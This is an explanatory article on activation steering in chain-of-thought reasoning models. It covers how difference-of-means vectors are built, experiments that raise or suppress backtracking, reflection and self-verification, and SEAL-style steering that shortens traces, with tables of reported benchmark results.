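# Steering Reasoning Behaviors in Chain-of-Thought Models

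## Reasoning models and how a direction is added to their activations

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it gives its answer. OpenAI popularized the approach with o1 in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a model's weights can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each word, and can change them while the model is writing. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to these activations. Since 2025 researchers have steered reasoning models to make them recheck their work more or less often, and to learn how training organizes such behavior inside the model.

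### What a reasoning trace looks like

The reasoning trace is the chain of thought that the model writes before its final answer, like rough work on scrap paper. Below is a short invented trace for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5?"

| Text of the trace | Label |
|---|---|
| There are 50 even numbers and 20 multiples of 5, and 50 + 20 = 70. | Deduction |
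| So the answer is 70. | Answer proposal |
| Wait, let me check with the numbers up to 10. That's 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, so six, but adding 5 and 2 gives seven. | Reflection |
| So adding the counts is wrong. I'll drop 70 and deal with the overlap first. | Backtracking |
| The 10 multiples of 10 got counted twice, and 70 − 10 = 60. | Deduction |
| Alternatively, count what is left out: numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. | Thought switch |
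| There are 40 of those, and 100 − 40 = 60. | Deduction |
| So the answer is 60. | Answer proposal |

Reflection is a passage in which the model rechecks its earlier work. In backtracking, the model abandons its current line of reasoning or reopens an answer to try something else. A thought switch is a move to a different approach, not necessarily because of an error. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) count a sentence as an answer proposal if it contains an answer value and the model could plausibly stop reasoning within the next couple of sentences. They do not count "Maybe the answer is 60" as an answer proposal.

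Studies categorize reasoning behaviors differently. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to sort passages under six labels, including deduction, backtracking, example testing and statements of uncertainty, and reports that GPT-4o sometimes mislabeled them. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for shortening traces, split each trace at its blank lines and used keywords to sort the pieces into execution, reflection and transition. A sentence that opens with "Wait" can therefore count as backtracking in the first study and as reflection in the second.

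### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Both training routes start from a base model, which has learned to predict text and nothing more. One route is reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the recipe for an experimental version called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then gave each attempt points for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares every attempt with the others in its group:

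A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's own reward and A its advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format. The correct ones get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, while other terms in the objective keep each update small. Nobody grades the individual steps, so whether a "Wait" gains or loses probability depends only on how the whole attempt turned out. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and at one point its use of "wait" during reflection rose suddenly.

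R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning to R1's training and alternated it with reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example texts.

Distillation uses fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning, to train a smaller model to predict a stronger model's traces token by token. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way from Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), these distilled models performed better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning as R1.

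The R1-Distill models became the standard subjects of steering research, partly because the small ones take little compute to run. The RL-trained models that appear most often beside them are QwQ-32B and Qwen3 32B from Alibaba's Qwen team, Olmo 3 Think from the Allen Institute for AI, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was made by applying reinforcement learning directly to base models. Venhoff and colleagues showed early on that they could increase and decrease backtracking in three R1-Distill models, but they left open whether the same would hold for RL-trained ones. The doubt is reasonable because a distilled model learned to write "Wait" by imitating its teacher, and may not produce the word through the same mechanism.

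### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model converts each token of text into a starting vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

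A change to a hidden state in a middle layer therefore affects all the layers above it. It also affects the rest of the trace, because later tokens attend to the altered ones and build on the text the model generated.

### The difference of means

Most studies get their steering vector from simple averages. To find a direction for backtracking, a researcher collects traces, marks where the model backtracks, and records the hidden states at one layer. The vector is

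v = (mean hidden state where the behavior occurs) − (mean hidden state over all examples)

Some studies subtract the mean of the examples without the behavior instead of the overall mean, which changes the length of v but not its direction. If a share p of the examples shows the behavior, the overall mean is p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are the means with and without it. Subtracting this from m₊ gives v = (1 − p)(m₊ − m₋).

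Averaging removes features specific to individual problems but keeps whatever the marked passages have in common, including features we don't want. For example, if a model backtracks mostly late in its traces, v will also contain something like "late in the trace". Cheng and colleagues checked their own direction for this and concluded that position did not explain the direction.

Steering then adds the vector during generation:

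h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behavior. Take hidden states of only two numbers. Let the behavior mean be (3, 1) and the overall mean (1, 2), so that v = (2, −1). Now take a token with h = (1, 3). Its dot product with v, which measures how far it lies along that direction, is 1·2 + 3·(−1) = −1. With α = 0.5 the new hidden state is

h' = (1, 3) + 0.5·(2, −1) = (2, 2.5)

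and its dot product with v is 2·2 + 2.5·(−1) = 1.5. On the same scale the overall mean sits at 0 and the behavior mean at 5. The token has moved from slightly below average to about a third of the way towards a typical instance of the behavior.

Values of α from different papers are hard to compare because researchers scale v differently and steer at different places. Venhoff and colleagues rescale v to the length of the average hidden state, which other studies do not do. Chen and colleagues add their vector only at the blank lines between thoughts, with α = 1. Cheng and colleagues use α = 0.1 when they steer from the first token of the trace onwards, because stronger steering risks degenerate text.

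A change in the average frequency of backtracking can also hide a lot of variation among example pairs and among inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works more reliably when the differences within individual pairs of examples point the same way. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found that the standard vector moves behavior in the wrong direction on many inputs.

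### What the experiments measure

Besides the frequency of a behavior, most studies report accuracy and trace length in tokens. The token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate, varies widely between studies. Venhoff and colleagues allow 1,000 tokens per response, while Cheng and colleagues allow 32,768. A tight budget distorts results because a model that runs out of tokens never gives its answer. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found that 56.7% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on AIME 2025 went past 10,000 tokens. With a budget of about that size, steering that shortens traces can raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

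Overthinking means continuing to reason after it has stopped helping. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 does this on simple questions. Cheng and colleagues counted answer proposals in three 32-billion-parameter models and found that 84 to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times on average. Most of that rechecking changed nothing, although nobody can tell in advance which recheck will catch a mistake. Underthinking means abandoning promising approaches before working them out. It can also produce long traces, with many switches between lines of thought, so length alone does not distinguish it from overthinking.

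Four test sets recur throughout the literature:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set. The three models of Cheng and colleagues already solve about 95%, which leaves steering little to improve except length.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from high-school competitions, graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues measured 67.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and 85.8% for the 7-billion one.
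- AIME is a yearly American competition for strong high-school students. A year's two papers have 30 problems together, so a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 2026 problems R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 63.3%, Qwen3 32B 71.7% and Olmo 3 32B Think 80.8%.
- GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which the same three models score between 60 and 67%.

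### Readable, steerable, used

A study of a direction can test whether researchers can read the property from the hidden states, whether adding the direction changes the model's behavior, and whether the model relies on the direction without intervention. A positive result on one test is some evidence for a positive result on the next, but does not establish it.

A property can be readable from a hidden state without being steerable, because later layers may not use the part of the state that encodes it. Suppose that the first number of a hidden state is 5 whenever the model is about to backtrack and 0 otherwise, and that no later layer uses that number. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, could predict backtracking perfectly from it, but changing it would not affect the model's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call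 such a direction causally disconnected.

Nwadike and colleagues found such a gap in a 3-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch on an arithmetic search game. Towards the end of a trace, their probes distinguished successful from failed attempts with an AUROC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then steered with the probe's direction, with a difference of means, and with vectors optimized for correct answers, but none of these gave a consistent gain. In one of the better configurations, 5 of 256 problems went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. This is a toy model, and correctness may be harder to steer than a habit like rechecking. Across larger models and other behaviors, readability and steerability do tend to go together. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the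 two groups of hidden states are better separated. Its evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that separation.

Showing that a model uses a direction is harder than showing that the direction can steer it. Makelov and colleagues also describe dormant directions. Activations do not vary along these directions across the ordinary runs being compared, but pushing activations along them changes the output. A vector optimized for an effect can exploit a dormant direction. A pure difference of means should give that direction no weight, since the two groups do not differ along it. But difference-of-means steering can still push hidden states much further than they ever move without steering.

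For this reason, a good experiment also tries other vectors of the same length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) made this comparison on simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalized scale, while the four comparison vectors reached at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector's score of 0.544 would also have looked like a success on its own, but three vectors from other sources scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665.

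Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt can put a model into exactly the state that steering produces. The same argument applies to a tiny random change to the activations, so the proof doesn't show that steered states are far from those a prompt can produce. However, when they searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models, they found none that came close to the steered states.

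Evidence that the model uses v has to come from ordinary runs. A researcher can remove the part of each hidden state that lies along v and see whether the behavior becomes rarer. If it does, the behavior probably depended on something in that direction. Otherwise, the model may still use v, since normally inactive backup components can take over when the usual ones are disrupted.

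## Experiments that steer backtracking, uncertainty and example testing

Venhoff and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for several reasoning behaviors and steered with each of them. They first read 100 DeepSeek-R1 traces and 100 GPT-4o answers to compare them, then chose six behaviors: initializing (restating the task), deduction, adding knowledge (recalling a fact), example testing (trying out a case to check a hypothesis), stating uncertainty, and backtracking. GPT-4o labeled the behaviors, and its instructions defined backtracking broadly, as the model deciding to change its approach, so the category includes thought switches.

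### How often the behaviors occur

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, lateral thinking and creative problem solving. They compared five R1-Distill models with five ordinary Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes on 100 of these tasks. The R1-Distill models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, while the ordinary models averaged 14.4. The table shows the average share of sentences under each label.

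| Behavior | R1-Distill models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4% | 1% |
| Uncertainty | 9% | 2% |
| Example testing | 6% | 5% |
| Adding knowledge | 15% | 24% |
| Initializing | 7% | 9% |
| Deduction | 52% | 57% |

Backtracking and uncertainty differ most between the R1-Distill models and the ordinary models. Multiplying the averages gives roughly one backtracking sentence per response in the R1-Distill models and one in every seven responses in the ordinary models. Example testing makes up almost the same share of both groups' responses, so the R1-Distill models do more of it mainly because they write more. Both groups also initialize and deduce, so Venhoff and colleagues steered only the other four behaviors.

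### From labeled passages to a steering vector

The steering experiment used the R1-Distill versions of Llama-8B, Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B. For every labeled passage, the researchers took the hidden states of up to ten tokens in the passage and of the token before it. The preceding token matters because when a passage opens with "Wait", the model predicts that word at the period ending the previous sentence. The researchers averaged these hidden states for each behavior and subtracted the overall mean, which gave one candidate vector per behavior at every layer.

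To choose a layer, Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation of a method called activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation *a* with a different one, a_patch, lets the model finish its computation, and measures how much the output changes:

ΔL = L(with a_patch) − L(with a)

L is a measure of the difference between two outputs. Here it is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer and position, which gets expensive over 500 traces. Attribution patching estimates the result from the gradient instead:

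ΔL ≈ (a_patch − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a lists how quickly L changes when each number in *a* changes a little. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for all layers. In this experiment the patched activation is a + u, where u is the candidate vector, so the estimate reduces to u · ∂L/∂a. For u = (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1), the estimate is 2·0.3 − 1·0.1 = 0.5.

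This estimate is good for small changes, but u is a large change because it has the length of an average hidden state. The formulas also don't specify what the KL divergence compares the prediction with. It can't be the model's unchanged prediction, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. The researchers also average absolute values, so a layer scores high whenever the vector strongly affects the next token, even if that effect is unrelated to backtracking. The scores can therefore identify sensitive layers, but testing the vectors requires steering with them.

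The scores peaked in the middle layers. In Llama-8B the researchers chose layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviors. In Qwen-1.5B they chose layers 15 to 18 of 28. In Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers, they chose layer 24 for adding knowledge and layer 29 for the other behaviors. They passed over high-scoring early layers in Llama-8B because the vectors there resembled the starting vectors of particular tokens and would probably have promoted words rather than a behavior.

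### Steering on new tasks

Venhoff and colleagues then steered the models on 50 tasks not used to build the vectors. In all three models, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing increased the share of that behavior, and subtracting the vector reduced it.

One example task is to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. Without steering, Qwen-14B soon calculates that there are 22,100 possible hands. With the adding-knowledge vector, it first writes that a deck has four suits of 13 cards each and that combinations matter when cards are not replaced, and gives the formula for combinations.

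GPT-4o's labels both define the vectors and score the outcome, so the experiment shows that the vectors affect the behaviors as GPT-4o labels them, which is a weaker result than control over the behaviors themselves. If GPT-4o labeled every sentence with "Wait" as backtracking, the experiment would produce a vector for writing "Wait", and its effect would be scored as a success. Some labels in the published examples are debatable. In the card problem, GPT-4o applies the uncertainty label to a sentence in which the model divides 52 by 6, gets 8.666..., and decides to compute step by step instead. A second labeling model or a human check would have helped, and the researchers suggest both for future work.

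The limit of 1,000 tokens per response is another weakness. On competition problems, these models' traces often run to several thousand tokens, so the experiment captures their beginnings but misses much of the rechecking that follows the first proposed answer. Shares are also an awkward measure, because the share of backtracking rises if the model writes fewer deductions, even when it backtracks no more than before.

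The main results also don't include a comparison with other vectors of the same length, which would show how much adding any vector that large disturbs the model. They count behaviors rather than correct answers, so they can't show whether a model that backtracks more also solves more problems. Some of the tasks, such as the creative ones, have no single correct answer.

### Reflection and accuracy in reasoning models

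Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in *From Emergence to Control* and built their reflection vector from a more closely matched contrast. In traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they took the hidden state of the token before the word "wait", which made up about 97% of the reflection keywords they found. This token is often a period or a closing bracket. For comparison, they took the same kinds of tokens from places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Since both groups contain the same punctuation, the difference between them should mostly come from whether the model is about to reflect.

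The pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reflected in 0.6% of its responses on MATH-500, too few to compute a good average. So the researchers gave it the beginnings of R1-Distill traces, each cut off just before a "wait", and let it continue. It then reflected in 18.6% of cases. They conclude that reflection already exists in the pretrained model, although text in the style of a reasoning model may itself make "wait" more likely.

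Their steering rule differs from the usual h' = h + αv:

h' = h + α(h·v)v

The push now depends on how far the hidden state already lies along v. Taking the dot product of both sides with v gives

h'·v = (1 + α|v|²)(h·v)

so the rule multiplies the existing component by a constant. Take v = (2, −1), for which |v|² = 5, and h = (1, 3), for which h·v = −1. With α = 0.1 the component becomes 1.5 · (−1) = −1.5. The token started on the non-reflective side and a positive α has pushed it further in that direction, whereas ordinary addition would have moved it towards reflection. A negative α shrinks the component, and α = −1/|v|² removes it entirely. The rule therefore exaggerates or flattens the distinctions that the model already makes between tokens.

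Zhu and colleagues chose α on 10% of the data and tested on the rest, with five runs per setting and a budget of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows percent accuracy without steering and with enhanced reflection, and average length in tokens on MATH-500.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.1 → 87.4 | 29.2 → 33.5 | 14.0 → 18.9 | 4,755 → 9,458 |
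| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.7 → 93.5 | 55.8 → 58.2 | 27.1 → 34.6 | 3,585 → 8,959 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.5 → 36.9 | 0.2 → 6.1 | 5.7 → 6.8 | 1,515 → 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 → 56.8 | 3.9 → 16.1 | 16.2 → 14.8 | 1,294 → 2,671 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0 → 57.7 | 3.5 → 16.5 | 30.9 → 34.1 | 1,613 → 2,887 |

The reasoning models' gains in mathematics are small and come with much longer outputs. The 7-billion-parameter model gains 0.8 points on MATH-500 while writing two and a half times as much. Its 2.4-point gain on AIME is less than one problem out of 30. The paper's text reports a 12% gain on MATH-500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, but the table shows 3.3 points. The 12-point gain is for Qwen2.5 7B, which had no reasoning training.

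The 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 14.0% on GPQA without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Many of its responses probably contained no answer that the grading program could read. If so, some of the improvement to 18.9% with steering may come from more readable answers rather than better physics or chemistry.

Subtracting reflection lowered the reasoning models' scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points and shortened their traces by 11 to 32%. Many later studies tried to improve this trade-off.

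The gains for models without reasoning training are much larger, up to 13.7 points on MATH-500. It is less clear that reflection caused them, because the table reports accuracy and length but not how often the steered models reflect. A pretrained model that writes twice as much may be working through more steps rather than reflecting more. Venhoff and colleagues, by contrast, counted behaviors but left out correctness.

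### Reflection on someone else's mistake

A model that solves most problems at the first attempt makes few mistakes that reflection could correct, so Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, supplied the mistakes themselves. They gave two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B, grade-school word problems, each with a flawed solution. In one problem, a man drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 mph, turns around, and drives 135 miles back toward home. The flawed solution puts him 180 miles from home instead of 45.

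The researchers then added one more word or symbol and let the model continue. After "Answer" the model in their example repeats 180. After "Wait" it subtracts 135 from 180 and gets 45. Accuracy over the whole test set depended heavily on this last word:

| Added at the end | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check" | 36–47% | 54–68% |
| "#", "%" or an end-of-text marker | 28–33% | 25–43% |
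| "Answer", "Result" or "Output" | 4–7% | 8–21% |

With the neutral endings in the middle row, both models scored between the other two groups.

Chang and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the added word for each group and subtracted one group's average from another's. They added the resulting vector at a single layer and only at that word. This usually moved accuracy in the intended direction, both on the word problems and on a second set of problems about the output of Python functions. Steering towards reflection had a smaller effect than steering away from it, and worked less well than writing "Wait" in the prompt.

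The vector may represent continuing more than reflecting. The researchers searched the vocabulary for other words whose hidden states lie along the same direction, and tested them as triggers. Gemma3-4B scored 70% with "Oops", higher than with any of the original words. But in Qwen2.5-3B the search also found "Then" and "Meanwhile", which scored 46% and 40%, above the 36% for "Wait". Neither word signals a recheck, but both keep the model from answering immediately. The scoring also favors longer responses, because it accepts any response that contains the correct number anywhere.

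This could also explain why suppression was easier. A model that has to answer immediately after a flawed solution will mostly copy the wrong result, but one that continues must still find the error. Suppression does not seem to be easier in general. In the reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested on MATH-500, enhancing reflection made the traces about 2 and 2.5 times as long, while suppressing it shortened them by at most a third.

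### How a model checks an answer

Reflection only helps if the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that make this judgment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with the R1-Zero recipe on one task, CountDown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the solution is 40 × 14 / 20.

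Training on one task made the model's traces almost identical in form. The model tries one combination after another and writes "(this works)" or "(not 28)" after each, so the researchers could examine the hidden state just before these labels in thousands of attempts. Probes on these states distinguished correct from incorrect attempts with more than 90% accuracy in nearly all layers.

They then worked from both ends of the model. In the later layers they examined the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

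MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + ...

Each weight m depends on the input x, and each vector v promotes certain words. Many of the vectors closest to the probe's direction promote words such as "success" and "correct", or "failed" and "not enough" in Chinese. Setting the success vectors to zero made the model less certain, but "this" remained its most likely next word. These vectors therefore contribute to the verdict but do not determine it alone.

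Lee and colleagues examined attention heads in the earlier layers. These are the units in each layer that carry information from one token to another. The model can check an attempt by comparing its result with the target in the prompt, so some heads should attend to the target when the two match. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave the target at least 10% of their attention. They ranked these 33 by how strongly their output would activate the success vectors, and switched them off one after another.

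Turning off three attention heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable the model's self-verification. On 300 problems that it had originally solved and confirmed, the model almost always failed to accept its correct solution, wrote "not", and kept searching. The activations of the success vectors fell to near zero or below. The heads probably detect the match and write it into the residual stream, then the later MLPs respond to it and the model writes "this works".

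Three other ways of ranking heads produced sets of 8, 17 and 17 heads that, like the set of three, disabled verification. One head in layer 17 appears in all of these sets. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only to have found critical components rather than the full circuit.

They also steered with the probe's direction, but only in a few examples rather than a systematic test. In one, the target was 46 and the model had reached 52, but it wrote "Yes, we got it!" and submitted the wrong equation. In another, it approved a wrong result but kept searching, and then wrote "No luck".

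CountDown is an unusually easy case because the prompt contains the correct result. In most problems, a model has no given answer to compare with and has to check its steps against what it knows. The mechanism was also more spread out in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. The researchers identified 552 of its 1,920 heads that attend to the target, and the smallest effective set they report has 351. Switching off so many heads is a blunt intervention, and the model often recovered anyway. It would reject a correct solution, then write "Wait", redo the sum and accept it.

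### One direction or several?

Venhoff and colleagues compared their vectors by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. They describe the vectors as largely orthogonal (perpendicular). Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-8B's hidden states, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

The numbers don't support that description for backtracking. The cosine between the backtracking and uncertainty vectors is 0.68 in Llama-8B and 0.78 in Qwen-14B. Between backtracking and deduction, the absolute cosines are 0.56 and 0.70, respectively. The vector for adding knowledge is more separate, with absolute cosines between 0.12 and 0.47 against the other behaviors. The comparison leaves out example testing. Some of the dependence between vectors comes from the method, since every vector subtracts the same overall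 mean, but that seems unlikely to account for all of it.

The backtracking and uncertainty vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.78, so moving 10 units along the backtracking vector also moves 7.8 units along the uncertainty vector. Steering may therefore increase backtracking partly by making the model less certain. Cheng and colleagues provide some support for this, since steering along their confidence direction also changes backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues argue that their steering results show two different mechanisms despite the overlap, but those results cover only each vector's effect on its own behavior, not the backtracking vector's effect on uncertainty.

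A direct test would remove the shared part. If b is the backtracking vector and u the uncertainty vector scaled to length 1, then

b' = b − (b·u)u

is perpendicular to u. In Qwen-14B, b' would keep about 63% of the length of b. If adding b' still increased backtracking while leaving statements of uncertainty alone, the two behaviors would have at least partly separate directions.

Reflection looks much the same across subjects. Zhu and colleagues extracted one vector from science questions and another from mathematics, and found a high cosine similarity between them. The science vector raised the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on MATH-500 to 86.4%, close to the 87.4% from the mathematics vector. Because the vectors differ from the embedding of the word "wait", Zhu and colleagues conclude that they encode something deeper than the word. That doesn't quite follow, because a vector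 in a middle layer can make a word more likely without resembling its embedding. The direction may also predate reasoning training. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* describes a direction from a base Llama model that induces backtracking in the model's distilled version.

Judging an answer and deciding to recheck it seem to be more distinct. When the disabled heads caused R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to reject a correct CountDown solution, the model could still write "Wait" and check again. That second check must have compared the result with the target using some mechanism that the researchers had not disabled.

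## Trials that save tokens by steering away from reflection

Every recheck uses tokens, so steering a model away from reflection should make it cheaper to run. Zhu and colleagues shortened traces this way, but accuracy fell somewhat. SEAL, which most later methods build on or are compared with, appeared to avoid that loss. In its main experiments, traces became shorter and accuracy usually rose.

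### How SEAL works

Chen and colleagues first compared correct and incorrect traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 problems of the same difficulty level. The incorrect traces contained many more thoughts, largely because of extra reflections and transitions, each of which usually led to several more execution steps. The researchers concluded that the extra thoughts may hurt performance. The causation could also run the other way, since a model that can't solve a problem will have more to recheck and more reason to switch approach.

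SEAL builds its vector once and then reuses it on new problems:

1. The model solves 1,000 training problems from MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 comes from.
2. A script splits each trace at its blank lines. A piece counts as a transition if it begins with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach". It counts as reflection if it begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "verify", "make sure" or "let me check". Everything else counts as execution.
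3. The script records the hidden state at the blank line belonging to each piece and averages these states by type.
4. The steering vector is S = (mean for execution) − (mean for reflection and transition).
5. During generation, the method adds S to the hidden state at every blank line in the trace.

S points towards execution, so adding it pushes the model away from reflection and transition. The model often predicts "Wait" at the blank line. Chen and colleagues steer at layer 20 of 28 in the two distilled models and at layer 55 in QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B. The table shows percent accuracy without and with SEAL, and the tokens saved. This version of LiveCodeBench has 400 Python programming problems.

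| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0 → 78.0 (30% saved) | 74.1 → 82.0 (50%) | 18.5 → 28.5 (16%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8 → 89.4 (21%) | 88.0 → 88.4 (29%) | 44.5 → 51.7 (13%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4 → 91.0 (19%) | 95.4 → 95.7 (25%) | 62.5 → 63.5 (12%) |

All three columns use the vector from MATH, so the direction carries over from mathematics to programming. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from reflection alone gave 88.6% accuracy on MATH-500, and steering away from transitions alone gave 87.8%. Steering away from execution lowered accuracy to 65.0%. Stronger steering removed more reflections and transitions, but did not always improve accuracy further.

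### Greedy decoding and the 11-point gain

The smallest model gained the most on MATH-500, at 11 points. These runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Small reasoning models can get stuck in loops under greedy decoding, because once a passage has appeared a few times, another copy of it may become the most probable continuation. With sampling, the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so it can leave a loop by chance.

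In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report the same comparison with sampling, averaged over three runs, using the final QwQ-32B instead of the preview version.

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.9 → 81.6 (26% saved) | 29.6 → 32.2 (15%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.7 → 91.3 (19%) | 49.7 → 56.3 (11%) |
| QwQ-32B | 91.1 → 92.5 (13%) | 76.2 → 82.8 (12%) |

With sampling and no steering, the smallest model scores 79.9% on MATH-500, higher than its score with SEAL and greedy decoding. Steering adds 1.7 points under sampling, compared with 11 under greedy decoding. Zhu and colleagues measured 84.1% for the same unsteered model with a budget of about 32,000 tokens, which also suggests that the 67.0% greedy baseline was unusually low.

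Most of those 9.3 points probably come from escaping repetition. Chen and colleagues show a trace in which the 7-billion-parameter model finds the correct answer several times, keeps rechecking it, and gets stuck in a loop with a wrong answer. They also found that SEAL mainly shortened traces with wrong answers. But they did not count the loops, so the exact share of the gain that comes from avoiding them is unknown.

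The token savings have replicated better than the accuracy gains. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) reran SEAL on Qwen3-1.7B with sampling and 400 other MATH problems. SEAL saved 16.4% of tokens and changed accuracy by −1.06 points (95% interval −2.38 to +0.25). In mathematics, then, SEAL appears to save tokens with little change in accuracy. The programming gains of 6.6 points for the two larger models in the sampling runs are harder to dismiss, but Vitenko tested only mathematics.

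### Pruned models that don't stop

Repetition is also a problem in pruned models. Pruning sets a large share of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer resources to run. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested pruned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the harder MATH-500 problems that the unpruned model solves. The model still solved 91.7% of them with 50% of its weights removed, and 77.8% with 60% removed. Most of the new failures were traces that did not end within 16,384 tokens. Their share rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

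At 60% pruning, 41.4% of the unfinished traces already contained the answer, which typically first appeared after about 2,100 tokens. For the model with half its weights removed, quadrupling the token budget on AIME 2025 reduced the share of unfinished traces from 42.5% to 12.5% but hardly changed accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether pruning had damaged the models' ability to stop reasoning by giving the pruned models traces written by the full model. Where the full model had stopped, the model with 60% of its weights removed still gave the end-of-thinking marker a probability above 0.92. With 70% removed, the probability fell to about 0.04. A moderately pruned model can therefore still end a good trace, but its own traces often become repetitive first.

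The researchers built a steering vector to counter this failure. They cut correct traces shortly after the answer had appeared and had the pruned model continue from each cut many times. They then took the mean hidden state of the continuations that ended and subtracted the mean of those that ran out of tokens. Both groups share the same problem and beginning, so this contrast is much better matched than SEAL's.

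Nguyen and colleagues tested six models on mathematics and programming, and report that adding the vector made pruned models finish more often, raised accuracy and shortened outputs. The vectors from versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 to 70% of the weights removed have pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.87, but this kind of vector is only weakly aligned with SEAL's. Steering towards a final answer therefore seems to differ from steering away from reflection, though both can help a model that repeats itself.

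### Cleaning up the steering vector

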